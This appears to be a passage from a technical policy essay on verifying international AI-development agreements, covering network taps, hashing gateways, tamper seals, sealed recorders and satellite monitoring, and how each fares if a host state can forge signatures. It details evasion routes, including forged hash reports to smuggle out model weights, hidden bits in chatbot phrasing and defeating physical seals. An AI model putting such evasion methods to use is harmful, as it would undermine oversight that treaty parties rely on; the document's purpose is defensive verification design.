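*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* names protecting the chip's private key as the main security issue for chips that report their own location. As a low-tech alternative, it suggests having inspectors count the chips and install cameras. It stresses that more access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

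One of its proposals needs almost no reporting. The inspectorate would limit how much data can flow in and out of a group of, for example, 128 chips. The chips could still exchange data quickly among themselves and send text to customers, but they couldn't efficiently join other groups in a large training run. A slow cable would set the limit physically, so the limit would hold without reports, but the inspectorate would still have to know that nobody had added a faster cable.

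### Plans that send someone to read the device

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* avoids signatures in two places where other plans might have assumed them. It suggests that inspectors check tamper-evident cameras on site and, with the host supervising, read the logs of power meters and other sensors there. Its stated reason for having the sensor logs read on site is to protect the host, because sending readings out of the building could create security problems. Reading them on site also protects the inspectorate, as does collecting camera pictures by hand.

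The report also proposes small clusters of trusted computers where the inspectorate could re-run a sample of the host's work. The inspectorate's staff would operate an off-site cluster themselves and see the results directly, while the host controlled what left the building.

The report's description of network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable, is less complete. It discusses the taps' supply chains, their tamper-evident housings and how both sides could vet the design. It says trusted chips would analyse the logs, but doesn't specify how those chips would check that a log came unaltered from the tap. Collecting all the data by hand isn't practical, because at 100 gigabytes a second a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. The report therefore suggests keeping random samples or processing the data immediately.

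### How does a network tap work?

Hashing is another way to handle all this data. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed a gateway that hashes everything entering or leaving a data centre, described in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026). They build on earlier proposals, including the "digital perimeters" in a 2025 Oxford survey by Harack and colleagues, which also commit to a cluster's traffic.

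Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot and the answer comes back as a stream of small packets, each carrying one token (a word or part of a word). The gateway treats the packets as follows:

1. It rewrites the parts of each packet that could hide a message. If a sender can choose between port numbers 5000 and 5001, for example, each connection can carry one hidden bit. At 1,000 connections a second, that adds up to about 10 megabytes a day. The gateway replaces the port number with a random one.
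2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which makes it harder to send a message through their timing.
3. It hashes the contents of a group of packets, say 150 at a time.
4. It sends the hash, and nothing else, to the inspectorate along a dedicated optical fibre.

The host keeps a full copy of the traffic. It also receives a copy of every hash through a passive splitter, a piece of fused glass that sends part of the light down a second fibre. The host can then recompute each hash and confirm that the gateway isn't leaking the host's secrets.

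Neither side would trust the other to choose the random numbers in step 1, because the choice could carry a message. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's. Both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them.

Suppose one answer is 120 tokens long and the next is 70. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash covers the remaining 40. Months later, the inspectorate can challenge the host to explain the first hash. The host gives both questions and both answers to a secure audit facility. Computers there rebuild the 150 packets, hash them and compare the result with the hash on file. They then run the declared model on the same questions to see whether it gives the same answers.

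The inspectorate never sees the text, but a hash hides its contents only if they are hard to guess. If each hash covered a single token, the inspectorate could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary and find the match. Hashing 100 packets together makes the contents too hard to guess this way.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that storage would cost less than 1% as much as the data centre, and they consider this estimate pessimistic. They assume a cluster of 100,000 chips producing 200 million tokens a second, with about 200 bytes of packaging for each token. The host would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year, on drives costing roughly €22.5 million.

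### How many hashes does the inspectorate have to check?

It can check a small random sample. If a share *p* of the records hides a violation and the inspectorate checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya, fits network taps into a larger plan for rival states. Cankaya calculates that 300 checks give the inspectorate a 95% chance of catching a host that cheats in 1% of its records, regardless of the data centre's size.

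In Cankaya's plan, the taps send the inspectorate signed hashes. To guard against tampering, the plan assumes continuous physical monitoring of the site in addition to seals and signing keys, and it uses several processors from different suppliers to check one another. Confidential data never leaves the facility, even in encrypted form, so the host doesn't have to worry that somebody will record it now and decrypt it once better attacks exist.

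### What if the host can forge the tap's signature?

Suppose the host has secretly trained a one-terabyte model and wants to move it out of the building. A 100-gigabit-per-second link can carry the model in 80 seconds. The tap hashes this traffic correctly and signs the hashes.

The host deletes those messages on their way to the inspectorate and replaces them with hashes of ordinary chatbot answers, with forged signatures. It prepared the answers earlier by running an approved model on made-up questions. If the inspectorate challenges one of these hashes, the host supplies the matching questions and answers, and the audit facility finds nothing wrong.

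The hash function has worked correctly, and the host can produce data that matches every commitment the inspectorate holds, but those commitments didn't come from the tap. More checks wouldn't help. The formula depends on the violation being somewhere in the list, and the host has removed it, so *p* and the chance of detection are both zero for any *n*.

Cankaya argues that a cheating host would have to make the inspectorate's equipment produce plausible false hashes, because the inspectorate would notice if the hashes stopped arriving. That attack is difficult, but a host that can forge signatures can write the false hashes itself without tampering with the equipment. Using processors from several suppliers doesn't prevent this if the host can break all their signature schemes.

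Hashes that the inspectorate received before the host could forge signatures still bind the host, and the inspectorate can challenge them years later. This makes hashed traffic more durable than most records of transient activity. However, it is hard to know when the host gained the ability to forge, since a state might keep such a discovery secret.

An inspector could also check the hashes in person. Cankaya suggests combining them in a Merkle structure, which hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value remains. With four hashes, the final value is H(H(*h*₁, *h*₂), H(*h*₃, *h*₄)), and changing any of the four changes it. Cankaya wants the taps to sign such values so that the host can't drop messages unnoticed. But if the tap also stored the latest value inside a sound housing, an inspector could read it there and compare it with the value calculated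 from the hashes at headquarters. Comparing these 32-byte values could show whether the host had altered any of a year's reports.

### Can a dedicated fibre replace the signature?

The gateway paper doesn't specify a signature for the hashes sent to the inspectorate over fibre. Cankaya and colleagues say the design relies on the physics of splitting light, so it doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. The splitters let the host see everything the inspectorate receives without interfering with the inspectorate's copy, but this protects the hashes only as far as the inspectorate controls the fibre.

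A device on the line belonging to the host also receives each hash and sends it out again, to stop the gateway from hiding messages in the timing or colour of its light. A second splitter returns a copy of the device's output to the inspectorate's hash processor, which can check whether the device has changed the hash.

If the processor finds a problem, it still has to tell headquarters, and the host can block the warning if it can only be sent through the host's device. Cankaya's working paper lists a version of this problem as an open question, asking what kind of alarm channel would be secure enough when the two sides' processors disagree.

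A signature would let headquarters detect the change directly, as long as the host couldn't forge it. But adding one would weaken the host's protection. The host accepts the gateway because it can recompute everything the gateway sends out. It can check an ECDSA signature but can't recompute it, because the signer chooses the secret number *k*. A dishonest gateway could try different values of *k* until the first few bits of the signature encoded part of a secret. Cankaya leaves timestamps out of the taps' messages because of a similar worry. Some RSA schemes avoid the problem because they allow only one valid signature for each message, and they would still work in case A.

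If the inspectorate guards the room at the data centre where the fibre ends, the hashes may not need a signature. Cankaya also raises this possibility, asking whether the inspectorate should have a representative in or near the facility. The working paper does not answer the question.

### Limiting what the host can smuggle out

Even when the hashes are genuine, the host could hide information in how a chatbot phrases its answers, since an answer can often be phrased in several ways. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token can carry about 0.1 bits of hidden information if the audit allows small differences when re-running the model. For a cluster of 200,000 chips working at full capacity, that comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. Re-running the model more exactly would reduce this rate.

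*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, focuses on measuring this leftover information. All traffic would pass through the inspectorate's "interlock", which would record commitments to the encrypted data. The inspectorate would then challenge the host to show that a permitted computation predicts a randomly chosen output well.

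Information theory measures what remains unexplained in bits of surprise. If the permitted computation gives the actual token a probability *q*, the token carries −log₂(*q*) bits, so a probability of 50% leaves one bit and a probability of 93% leaves about 0.1. The total over all the tokens is how much information the host could have smuggled out.

The limit applies only to outputs in the record. Forged signatures don't affect the limit if an inspector reads the record from the interlock or the inspectorate guards the whole connection. But if the record travels over the host's network, the host could, by forging signatures, replace it with hashes of well-predicted text and move the real data out unrecorded.

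The paper gives three ways to redo the computation. The host can rerun it inside an enclosure that the inspectorate controls, the inspectorate can rerun it inside an enclosure that the host controls, or the host can supply a zero-knowledge proof. Such a proof shows that a computation produced a certain output without revealing the private data used.

Cankaya also treats zero-knowledge proofs as a possible later replacement for the audit facility. They require a lot of computation, but proving only a sample of requests makes the amount more manageable. One system that Cankaya cites took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 100 chips out of a fleet of 200,000 could check enough requests each day to show, with 95% confidence, that no more than 0.028% of all requests involved violations.

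Zero-knowledge proofs don't need a signature to show that a computation is correct, but many of the most compact kinds use pairing-based cryptography, which is on the NSA's list. A host that could break it could forge proofs of false statements. Pairing-based proofs might fail in case A and would fail in case B. A survey that Cankaya cites found that two other families, zk-STARKs and VOLE-ZK, offer post-quantum security, though their proofs are larger. An inspectorate that chose zero-knowledge proofs to avoid trusting hardware would need to choose the type carefully.

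### How many physical mechanisms carry an unstated signature?

By the rule below, four of eleven devices depend on signed data. The eleven are the main devices outside the AI chip that must send something to the inspectorate or obey its messages, taken from *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Cankaya's working paper and the gateway paper. The count leaves out passive parts such as splitters, which send no reports of their own.

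A device has an unstated signature if its messages may have to cross ground that the host controls and the plan's description of the device doesn't say that a signature, a shared secret or an on-site inspector would authenticate them.

| Plan | Device | What would authenticate its messages | Does the plan say so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Power meters and other analogue sensors | Inspectors reading the logs on site | Yes |
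| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Cameras | Inspectors checking them on site | Yes |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Trusted computers for re-running work | The inspectorate's staff operating them | Yes |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Servers that need a licence to run | Signature on the licence | Yes, when describing the same lock on chips |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Network taps | Signature, shared secret or guarded cable | No |
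| Cankaya | Network taps | Signature on the hashes | Yes |
| Cankaya | Probes that test a machine's memory | Signature on the hashes, as for the taps | Yes, by analogy |
| Cankaya | Audit computers that send out verdicts | Signature or guarded link | Raised as an open question |
| Cankaya | Sensors for hidden radio and sound signals | Signature, shared secret or guarded cable | No |
| Cankaya | Cameras and sensors watching the site | Signature, shared secret or inspectors on site | No, though guards are an alternative |
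| Cankaya and colleagues | Gateway that sends hashes | Signature, shared secret or guarded fibre | No |

The total depends a little on judgement. It would fall to three if guards always watched the site in Cankaya's plan, and rise to five if we counted the open question about the audit computers as unstated.

Three of the eleven devices avoid signatures through physical access, and another three depend on signatures named in the plans. The plans do not describe any of the eleven as relying on a shared secret. The taps, the memory probes and the gateway use hash commitments, but the inspectorate still needs to know that each hash came from the right device.

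In Cankaya's plan, the radio and sound sensors alert the inspectorate only when they detect a violation. The host could therefore cut the connection without the inspectorate noticing, because the inspectorate expects no messages when there is no violation. Like the seals, the sensors would also need to send authenticated routine messages.

The network tap in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* and the gateway are probably the most serious of the four cases. Both record traffic that inspectors cannot observe on a later visit, and the rest of the verification process relies on their records. The gap in the gateway paper looks more like an omission than a mistaken belief about physics, since Cankaya's working paper, which draws on the gateway design, calls for signed hashes.

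## Which checks still work if an inspector goes in person?

A host that can forge signatures still has to deal with an inspector who opens the rack and looks inside. How much the visit recovers depends on whether the evidence still exists and whether the host has had a chance to change it. On that basis, checks on AI computing draw on four kinds of evidence:

- Lasting evidence, such as a cut seal, a missing chip or a new cable. An inspector can read it directly, so the inspectorate loses only speed.
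- Sealed recordings of transient activity, such as three months of power readings on a memory card. The inspectorate no longer needs the signature, but it has to trust the recorder's housing, the cable from the sensor and the seals on both.
- Live remote readings, such as a door alarm or a location check. These are worth little until somebody makes the device secure again.
- Observation from outside, such as satellite images. The host never handles these, so forged signatures make almost no difference.

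One device can supply more than one kind of evidence. For example, a camera provides a live reading through its feed and a sealed recording on its internal card.

### How do inspectors check a passive seal?

The IAEA's standard passive seal is the metal cup seal, which it adapted in 1966 from a seal used by the US tax service. A wire runs around the item, and both ends go into a coin-sized copper and brass cup that snaps shut. Before issuing a seal, staff scratch the inside, add solder and photograph the result. At the next visit, the inspector checks the wire and the container, cuts the wire and takes the seal back to Vienna. Staff there open it and compare the markings with the photograph.

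The agency uses about 18,000 of these seals a year. The material for each costs perhaps a dollar, but according to Nuclear Engineering International, examining the returned seals occupies about two staff members. They look and feel for signs of tampering, which is partly a matter of judgement. The result also has to wait until the inspector returns.

An inspector can check a Cobra seal on the spot. Its loop is a bundle of optical fibres, and closing the seal pushes in a blade that cuts some of them at random. Light sent through the bundle then makes a pattern unique to that seal, which the inspector photographs when installing the seal and again at each visit. A Cobra seal costs about $100 and takes longer to fit. According to Hymel, the IAEA used about 1,200 a year.

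The IAEA's newer field-verifiable seal is meant to be as easy to use as the metal cup and as quick to check as the Cobra. According to Wagman's *Small device, big effect*, it consists of aluminium and polycarbonate with patterns etched into the surface, and it needs no tools or battery. The inspector attaches a reader with its own lens and light, takes three reference photographs and sends them to headquarters. On a later visit, the reader takes new photographs for comparison. It also logs who fitted or checked the seal, where and when. The agency planned to expand the seal's use from 2023 and eventually retire the metal cup.

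Wagman counts over 17,000 passive seals verified in 2021. An IAEA news report gives a figure of 27,900 for the same year, possibly because it includes electronic seals.

None of these seals contains a key, so a break in public-key cryptography doesn't affect them. However, a passive seal shows that somebody opened a rack but not when. It also covers only the opening, so inspectors have to examine the rest of the container too. Smartt and Gastelum (2015), in *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey*, warn that inspectors may be unable to see the back or underside of a large container. For metal containers that the host owns, they suggest eddy-current testing, which measures how currents flow in the metal and compares the result with an earlier reading.

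Seals are also a problem in data centres, because technicians open racks to replace failed parts and each repair uses up a seal. According to *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators*, the IAEA sometimes lets a site's own staff either apply seals or remove them, but not both. A host could therefore cut a seal to make an urgent repair, but an inspector would have to fit the next one. Passive seals are better suited to chips in storage or machines that the parties have agreed to switch off.

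The longer a seal stays in place, the more time the host also has to plan an attack on it, so White, Parada and colleagues (2024), in *Puck Passive Loop Seal*, recommend replacing seals periodically. Their own design, from Sandia, turns black when air gets in, which would make an inspector's judgement much easier, but it isn't ready. Of 83 prototypes built for testing, one changed colour by itself and four more did so when the team threaded the wire. After three or four months at room temperature, an untouched seal can also look dark enough to be mistaken for a damaged one.

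### Counting chips and tracing cables

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates counting chips by their unique identifiers as highly feasible within a year. An inspector can do this without cryptography, but a label is weak evidence. Avellar and Grunewald note that serial numbers on chips and racks may be forgeable, and the dummy servers in the Super Micro case allegedly carried convincing serial numbers.

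Inspectors can check for dummy servers by having some servers opened. If 1% of the servers in a large hall are dummies, opening 300 at random gives at least a 95% chance of finding one, by the same formula that Cankaya uses for traffic records. Confirming that a chip is the model on its label may require a laboratory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes an auditing framework whose highest level includes destructive tests on samples of hardware, but the framework's authors think that level is not yet feasible.

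Wiring is easier to check in person. If an agreement allows only a slow cable between two groups of chips, an inspector can follow the cable and see what it connects to. But unless the sockets were sealed, the inspector can't tell whether somebody connected a faster cable last month and then removed it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests inspecting the data centre while it is still under construction to make sure that no cable leads to an undeclared room.

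*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that both sides jointly watch every entrance through which chips could pass, with the START nuclear treaty as a precedent. Inspectors can do this in person without digital signatures, but a camera read remotely would need them.

Even if going in person only slows a check, the delay can be serious. If a host took 1,000 H100 chips the day after a visit and ran them elsewhere at 40% of their rated speed, they would perform about 3.5 × 10^22 operations a day. They would reach 10^24, the threshold above which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans training, in 29 days. Inspectors who visited every three months would find the chips gone after the host had done three times that amount. With only 100 chips, the host would need about 290 days, so quarterly visits would be frequent enough.

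### Can a sealed recorder replace a live report?

A visit helps check transient activity only if something on the site recorded it and the host couldn't alter the record. Many of these records are small. If a meter on each of 300 racks stores a two-byte reading every second, 90 days of readings take up about 4.7 gigabytes in total, which fits on a cheap memory card.

Hashes of network traffic take up more storage. On a cluster producing 200 million tokens a second, the gateway designed by Cankaya and colleagues would make about 1.3 million hashes a second if each covered 150 tokens. Those hashes would fill over 300 terabytes in 90 days. Keeping only the latest Merkle value on site would be simpler.

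The recorder has to keep data for longer than the host can delay an inspection. If it overwrites data after 90 days, a host that keeps inspectors out for four months destroys a month of evidence without touching the device.

The cable between sensor and recorder is usually the harder part. *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008) describes the IAEA's rule that equipment must authenticate data cryptographically before the data leaves a tamper-indicating enclosure. If the sensor can't do this, the enclosure has to extend along the whole cable as a metal conduit. The designers of one nuclear plant overlooked the rule, so workers had to fit several hundred metres of conduit with sealed junction boxes after the building was finished. Inspectors must examine the conduit at intervals, with an escort and sometimes from scaffolding.

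Baker, Sanders and colleagues (2015), in *Passive Noise Analysis Studies on Tampering Indication*, consider conduit and visual inspection impractical for cables of 50 metres or more. They tried monitoring the cable itself by comparing its electrical noise with an earlier recording. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Time-Domain Reflectometry for Tamper Indication in Unattended Monitoring Systems for Safeguards* (2014) describes a related project that sent pulses down a cable and looked for changes in the echoes. Both were research projects, and their warnings would need a secure log of their own.

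It is far easier to have no cable between the sensor and the recorder. The IAEA's newer cameras and Sandia's seals already keep their records inside the same housing as the sensor. A power meter or network tap could do the same, and requiring this in the original design would be much cheaper than adding it after the digital signatures are broken.

The most exposed arrangement is the opposite one, in which authenticated data crosses the host country's network and stays on the host's own computers. Tolk and colleagues mention at least one installation that works this way. This is reasonable as long as the authentication is secure. If it relies on signatures and the host learns to forge them, the host can rewrite the entire archive, and collecting the data in person doesn't help the inspector.

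A host that got inside even a well-sealed recorder undetected might replace months of readings. Johnston, Timmons and Warner (2007), in *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering*, designed a code to limit the damage. Inspectors load the recorder by hand with many random tables, each pairing the digits 0 to 9 with the same digits in a different order. The recorder uses each table to encode one digit and then erases it.

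Suppose a power reading starts with a 9, and the table turns it into a 4. A host that breaks in a week later may know the true reading and can see the 4, but the table is gone. If the host wants to change the recorded 9 to a 2, it has a one in nine chance of choosing the right code. A wrong guess causes no error message because headquarters will decode it as some other digit, so someone would have to notice erratic readings to detect the tampering.

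The tables take up 11 to 16 times as much memory as the data, which is manageable for power readings. The code has no public key, so it still works in all three cases. It fully protects only the readings made before the break-in. Later readings are safe only if the recorder detects the intruder and erases a two-byte secret in time.

### What can a visit do for a live reading?

An inspector who no longer trusts a location check can go and see whether the chip is in the rack, and one who doubts a door sensor can recount what is behind the door. However, a visit can't provide the earlier warning that an alarm should have given.

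Short-notice visits recover some of the lost speed. ABACC, the joint nuclear inspectorate of Brazil and Argentina, makes unannounced inspections. According to Sandia National Laboratories, up to two hours can pass between the announcement and the inspectors' arrival at the place they want to see, so ABACC covers that period with cameras that take pictures at short intervals. An operator would have little time to carry a thousand chips past such cameras, but could easily stop a training run before the inspectors arrived.

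An inspector can also make the device secure again by loading new keys or replacing it. The inspector first has to be sure that it is the original device and that nobody has altered it. The passive seals are important for this check because the IAEA also puts them on its own cameras and other instruments.

Until the inspectorate has secured its instruments, the parties could switch chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, since an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. They don't mention that a shutdown also lets inspectors check lasting evidence instead of transient activity. If an inspector disconnects the supply and seals the switch, an inspector can find out on a later visit whether anybody turned it back on. The inspectorate would still have to rule out a second supply, and the host may refuse to leave its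 chips idle for long.

### How much can an inspectorate see from outside?

Satellites show buildings, construction work, heat and cooling equipment. They still use cryptography, for instance to protect commands and deliver pictures, but an inspectorate that runs its own satellites controls both ends of the link, so it can load secret keys before launch. If it buys commercial pictures, it can compare those from several suppliers.

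Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The hidden overnight run on 1,000 chips in the earlier example would draw only about a tenth of that power. It would also take place at a site that was already known, and satellites can't show what the chips there are computing.

Public records help too. The research group Epoch AI combined them with satellite images to locate facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch looked only for large and visible sites, so a determined inspectorate should find more. Epoch also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and the rest to a mix of small and unknown owners.

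A host might also build where satellites can detect less. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a sea-floor site for 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically feasible, though only under demanding conditions. Its heat would be hard to detect except in shallow or calm water, but satellites could probably track the construction. Underground sites would be easier to maintain, and builders could pass the work off as mining.

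The same paper describes underwater microphones as promising, especially if the parties agree to have them in their own waters. A microphone placed there is no longer an outside instrument, and if its data comes ashore through the host's cables, that data needs authentication just as a power meter's does. The same applies to heat and network sensors at a data centre's fence. Scher and colleagues think that perimeter monitoring can give some clues, but that reasonable assurance would probably require some mix of cameras, mechanisms on the chips and inspectors inside.

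After North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009, other countries had to monitor its nuclear program from outside, using satellite pictures, airborne particles and seismic data. Georgia Tech recounts that they lost continuity of knowledge. AI computing would be harder to monitor from outside, because it releases no particles that could be detected across a border.

### How far can an inspectorate trust the seals?

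In-person checks rely heavily on seals, and there is evidence that seals are weak. Roger Johnston and colleagues on the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory studied them for 15 years. Using tools that almost anyone could get, they opened every seal they studied, including passive and electronic ones for nuclear use, and left it so that the usual inspection would find nothing wrong.

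*New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports that one practised person took a median of 43 seconds to defeat a seal, across the 244 seals that Johnston's team examined most closely. More expensive seals were only slightly harder to defeat, with each extra dollar per seal adding an average of 0.3 seconds.

Speed is probably the least relevant of these findings for a data centre, because the host owns the building and has plenty of time. Whether a careful inspector would notice an attack matters more, but the evidence on that is weaker. Of the 393 attacks the team developed, it proved 7% in blind or double-blind tests with the people who used or inspected the seals, and tested another 7% with them informally. For 52%, it demonstrated or described the attack to users, who agreed that it would work. For the remaining 34%, it had no users to ask and relied on its own experience.

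The team also tested seals against the inspection procedures in use at the time, where any existed. Johnston thinks those procedures are a large part of the problem. By his count, 60% of the attacks have simple and cheap countermeasures, and another 27% have feasible ones that cost more or take more effort. Most of these countermeasures change how people fit and inspect the seals. He wants inspectors to train on samples of attacked seals to learn what to look for. Johnston and colleagues doubt that many organisations will spend the time and money, even in nuclear inspection.

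Johnston's other remedy is a new kind of seal, the "anti-evidence" seal. The inspector stores a secret value in the seal when installing it, and the seal erases the value if it detects tampering. If the value is missing at the next visit, the inspector knows that somebody interfered. A host that doesn't know the value can't make a counterfeit that would pass inspection. An ordinary seal has to preserve the signs of tampering until an inspector arrives, which gives the adversary time to hide them.

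The secret is typically one or two bytes, so a host would have a 1 in 256 or 1 in 65,536 chance of guessing it. One byte seems too short for a site with 300 seals, though a longer secret would be easy to store. These seals use no public keys, so forgeable signatures wouldn't affect them. The team built nearly two dozen prototypes but doubts that even this approach can give an absolute guarantee.

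Tolk and colleagues explain that the IAEA requires a vulnerability study before it authorises any equipment, and that the study assumes an adversary who runs the facility and has the host state's help. In *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (2010), Brockman, Johnston and colleagues describe bringing the testers into the design team from the start, which produced an improved adhesive seal but took more time and money. In *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (2021), Enders, Baird and colleagues at the IAEA say that a new seal has to balance security against cost and usability.

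US laboratory staff say the IAEA received a modified version of the domestic metal cup seal, but Johnston and Morten Bremer Maerli, writing in Disarmament Diplomacy, call the changes very minor. Johnston's 2006 figures predate the field-verifiable seal, so they don't show how good that replacement is.

The argument was still going when Johnston (2014) wrote to *Physics Today* that current seals were no more than "security theater". Pierce Corden and David Hafemeister, whose article had provoked the letter, conceded a good deal in their reply. They wrote that seals cannot stand alone in a verification system and that combining several identifying features makes seals more robust. Jim Fuller, a former manager at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, had gone further in a letter to *Physics and Society*, writing that only two passive methods had satisfied US experts for the START treaty.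 Both were tags, which identify an object, one by a coating of reflective particles and the other by the pattern of ultrasonic echoes from inside it. Either might identify a server better than a serial number does.

Fuller thought that electronic seals resisted tampering best, partly because of the cryptographic keys inside them. If the seals use those keys only to make signatures that the host can forge, they lose much of that advantage.

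All this weakens the case for falling back on visits, but it also weakens the signed system, because private keys need secure enclosures. Johnston and colleagues regard the usual mechanical tamper switches on equipment cabinets as about equal to no tamper detection. An inspectorate that goes back to sealed recorders mostly relies on the same enclosures as before. It adds the cable, where there is one, and goes longer without news.

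A host with the authority's private key can forge reports from 300 seals without leaving its office, but to defeat 300 physical seals it has to send people to 300 racks, and any of those people may make a mistake or tell someone. Inspectors can further increase the chance of detecting tampering by mixing types of seal and choosing at random which ones to remove for laboratory examination.

More visits make the inspectors a more attractive target. Johnston complained in 2014 that the IAEA did no meaningful background checks on its staff. The Belfer Center's *ICYMI Anti-Doping Seals Can Be Beaten* makes a similar point about the alleged Russian doping scheme, in which people inside the testing programme helped. Pairing inspectors from different countries would be a sensible precaution.

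### What does the inspector bring along?

An in-person check may still depend on digital signatures if the inspector brings a reader, a laptop and a set of reference photographs, and it is then only as reliable as that equipment.

The simplest example is the reference photograph used to check a seal. Forged signatures don't threaten this check for the metal cup seal, because the photograph stays in Vienna and the seal is brought there for comparison. When inspectors check a seal on site, their seal reader needs the reference photographs. If these arrive over a network and only a signature protects them, a host able to forge it could supply photographs of a different seal. The inspector should load the reference photographs at headquarters before leaving, or photograph the seal on site and compare the pictures back at headquarters.

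The reader's software needs similar care. If the reader relies on signatures to decide which updates to accept, a forged update could make it report a match every time. Hashes remain secure in all three cases, so headquarters can give the inspector a printed hash of the correct software to check against. A separate, trusted computer has to calculate the hash of the installed software, since an altered reader could display the right answer. Tolk and colleagues also insist that equipment stay in a tamper-indicating enclosure during shipping and storage, because a locked cabinet is usually not enough.

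To save visits, Tolk and colleagues recommended that the IAEA remotely maintain and update instruments that stay on site, using an encrypted connection, where the operator agrees. If the signature scheme were broken, a forged update could make an instrument record whatever the host wanted without disturbing its housing. The inspectorate would have to turn off remote updates and install new software in person. It should assume that any instrument that accepted updates after the break is compromised, and replace its software before trusting new recordings.

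Some in-person checks rely on digital signatures, just as remote checks do. If an inspector plugs a laptop into a server and asks each chip to identify itself, the answer is convincing because the chip signs it. If the signature scheme were broken, a dummy device could give the same answer, and the inspector would have to physically examine the chip.

### What remains of each method?

The table assumes that the host can forge every signature a method uses and that the inspector's own equipment is sound. Devices that use a secret key loaded by hand, such as generation 1 seals, remain useful for remote checks.

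| Method | What is physical | What is signed | What remains remotely | What remains in person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cup seal | Wire, cup and markings | Nothing | It never reported remotely | Full value, after examination at headquarters |
| Cobra or field-verifiable seal | Light pattern or etched surface | Possibly the reader's software and reference photographs | It never reported remotely | Full value |
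| Chip count | Chips and labels | Chips' electronic identities, if inspectors use them | Nothing from electronic identities | The number present that day |
| Cable check | Cables and sockets | Nothing | It needs a visit anyway | The wiring that day |
| Electronic seal | Fibre loop and housing | Routine messages and alarms | Little or nothing, depending on the keys | The history in the seal's memory, if the housing is sound |
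| Camera | Light from the scene | Each picture or group of pictures | Leads, if the feed shows a violation | Pictures on the card inside the camera |
| Inspectorate's power meter | Current in a cable | Readings | Nothing that could clear the host | Stored readings, if the meter and its cable are sound |
| Cooling, vibration or door sensor | Heat, movement or a switch | Readings, at the sensor or gateway | Nothing that could clear the host | Stored readings, if there is a sealed recorder |
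| Network tap or gateway | Signals in a cable | Hashes of the traffic | Hashes received before the break | The latest Merkle value, if the device stores it |
| Location check | Travel time of a signal | The chip's reply | Distance to whatever holds the key | The chip itself, that day |
| Chip's record of its own work | The chip's memory | Certificates and job counts | Nothing | Very little |
| Satellite images | Light and heat | Nothing by the host | Full value | No visit needed |

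An in-person visit helps least with checking the chip's record of its own work, because the inspector can get that record only by querying the chip, which returns another signed statement.

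## Can shared secrets or new signatures replace the old ones?

If an inspectorate's signatures become forgeable, it can give its instruments a new signature scheme, or a secret that only the instrument and headquarters know. Which of these is good enough depends on who else must rely on the readings. Gustavus Simmons and others at Sandia worked on that question for nearly two decades.

### A seismometer that both sides can trust

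*Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* (Omura, 1990) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical ban on all nuclear tests, under which the United States and the Soviet Union install seismometers on each other's territory. The host suspects that the instruments also send out stolen secrets, so it wants to read every message. The other side wants to be sure that the host hasn't replaced the recording of an explosion with one of a quiet day. A tamper-proof module that signs each message inside the instrument would satisfy both sides.

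Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, set a stricter requirement, that the records should also convince a third party. Neither side should therefore be able to forge a record or disown a genuine one. A single signature can fail this requirement because the country that built the seismometer may have kept a copy of the device's private key. That country could then forge a record of an explosion, and the host could claim that a genuine record was forged.

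Simmons's solution is to chain two or more authentication channels. For the seal on rack 12, the host and the inspectorate could each supply a signing module, and a message would count only if it carried both signatures. Each side would have to trust only its own module, and nobody could make a false record without both keys. This protects each side against a dishonest partner, but it doesn't help if the host can break the signature scheme, because the host already has its own private key and could compute the inspectorate's.

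### When is a message authentication code enough?

A MAC still works in all three cases, but it fails Simmons's test because both sides hold the same key. Baldwin writes that joint use creates a new threat inside the secure perimeter, "the other party", and concludes that public-key cryptography is necessary. Sandia's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommends public-key cryptography for any agreement with many members. If dozens of states shared one MAC key, any of them could forge the data.

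A host can still read a message protected by a MAC, since the code is only attached to it. But the host can't check the code, so a rigged instrument could hide stolen information there. The amount would be small. A seal that sends six messages a day with 32-byte codes could leak at most 192 bytes a day through them, or 48 if the parties shorten the codes to 8 bytes. The inspectorate can also change the key every month and then give the host the old one, so that the host can recompute last month's codes and check that they contained nothing else. By then the host can't use the old key to forge that month's messages, because headquarters already has them.

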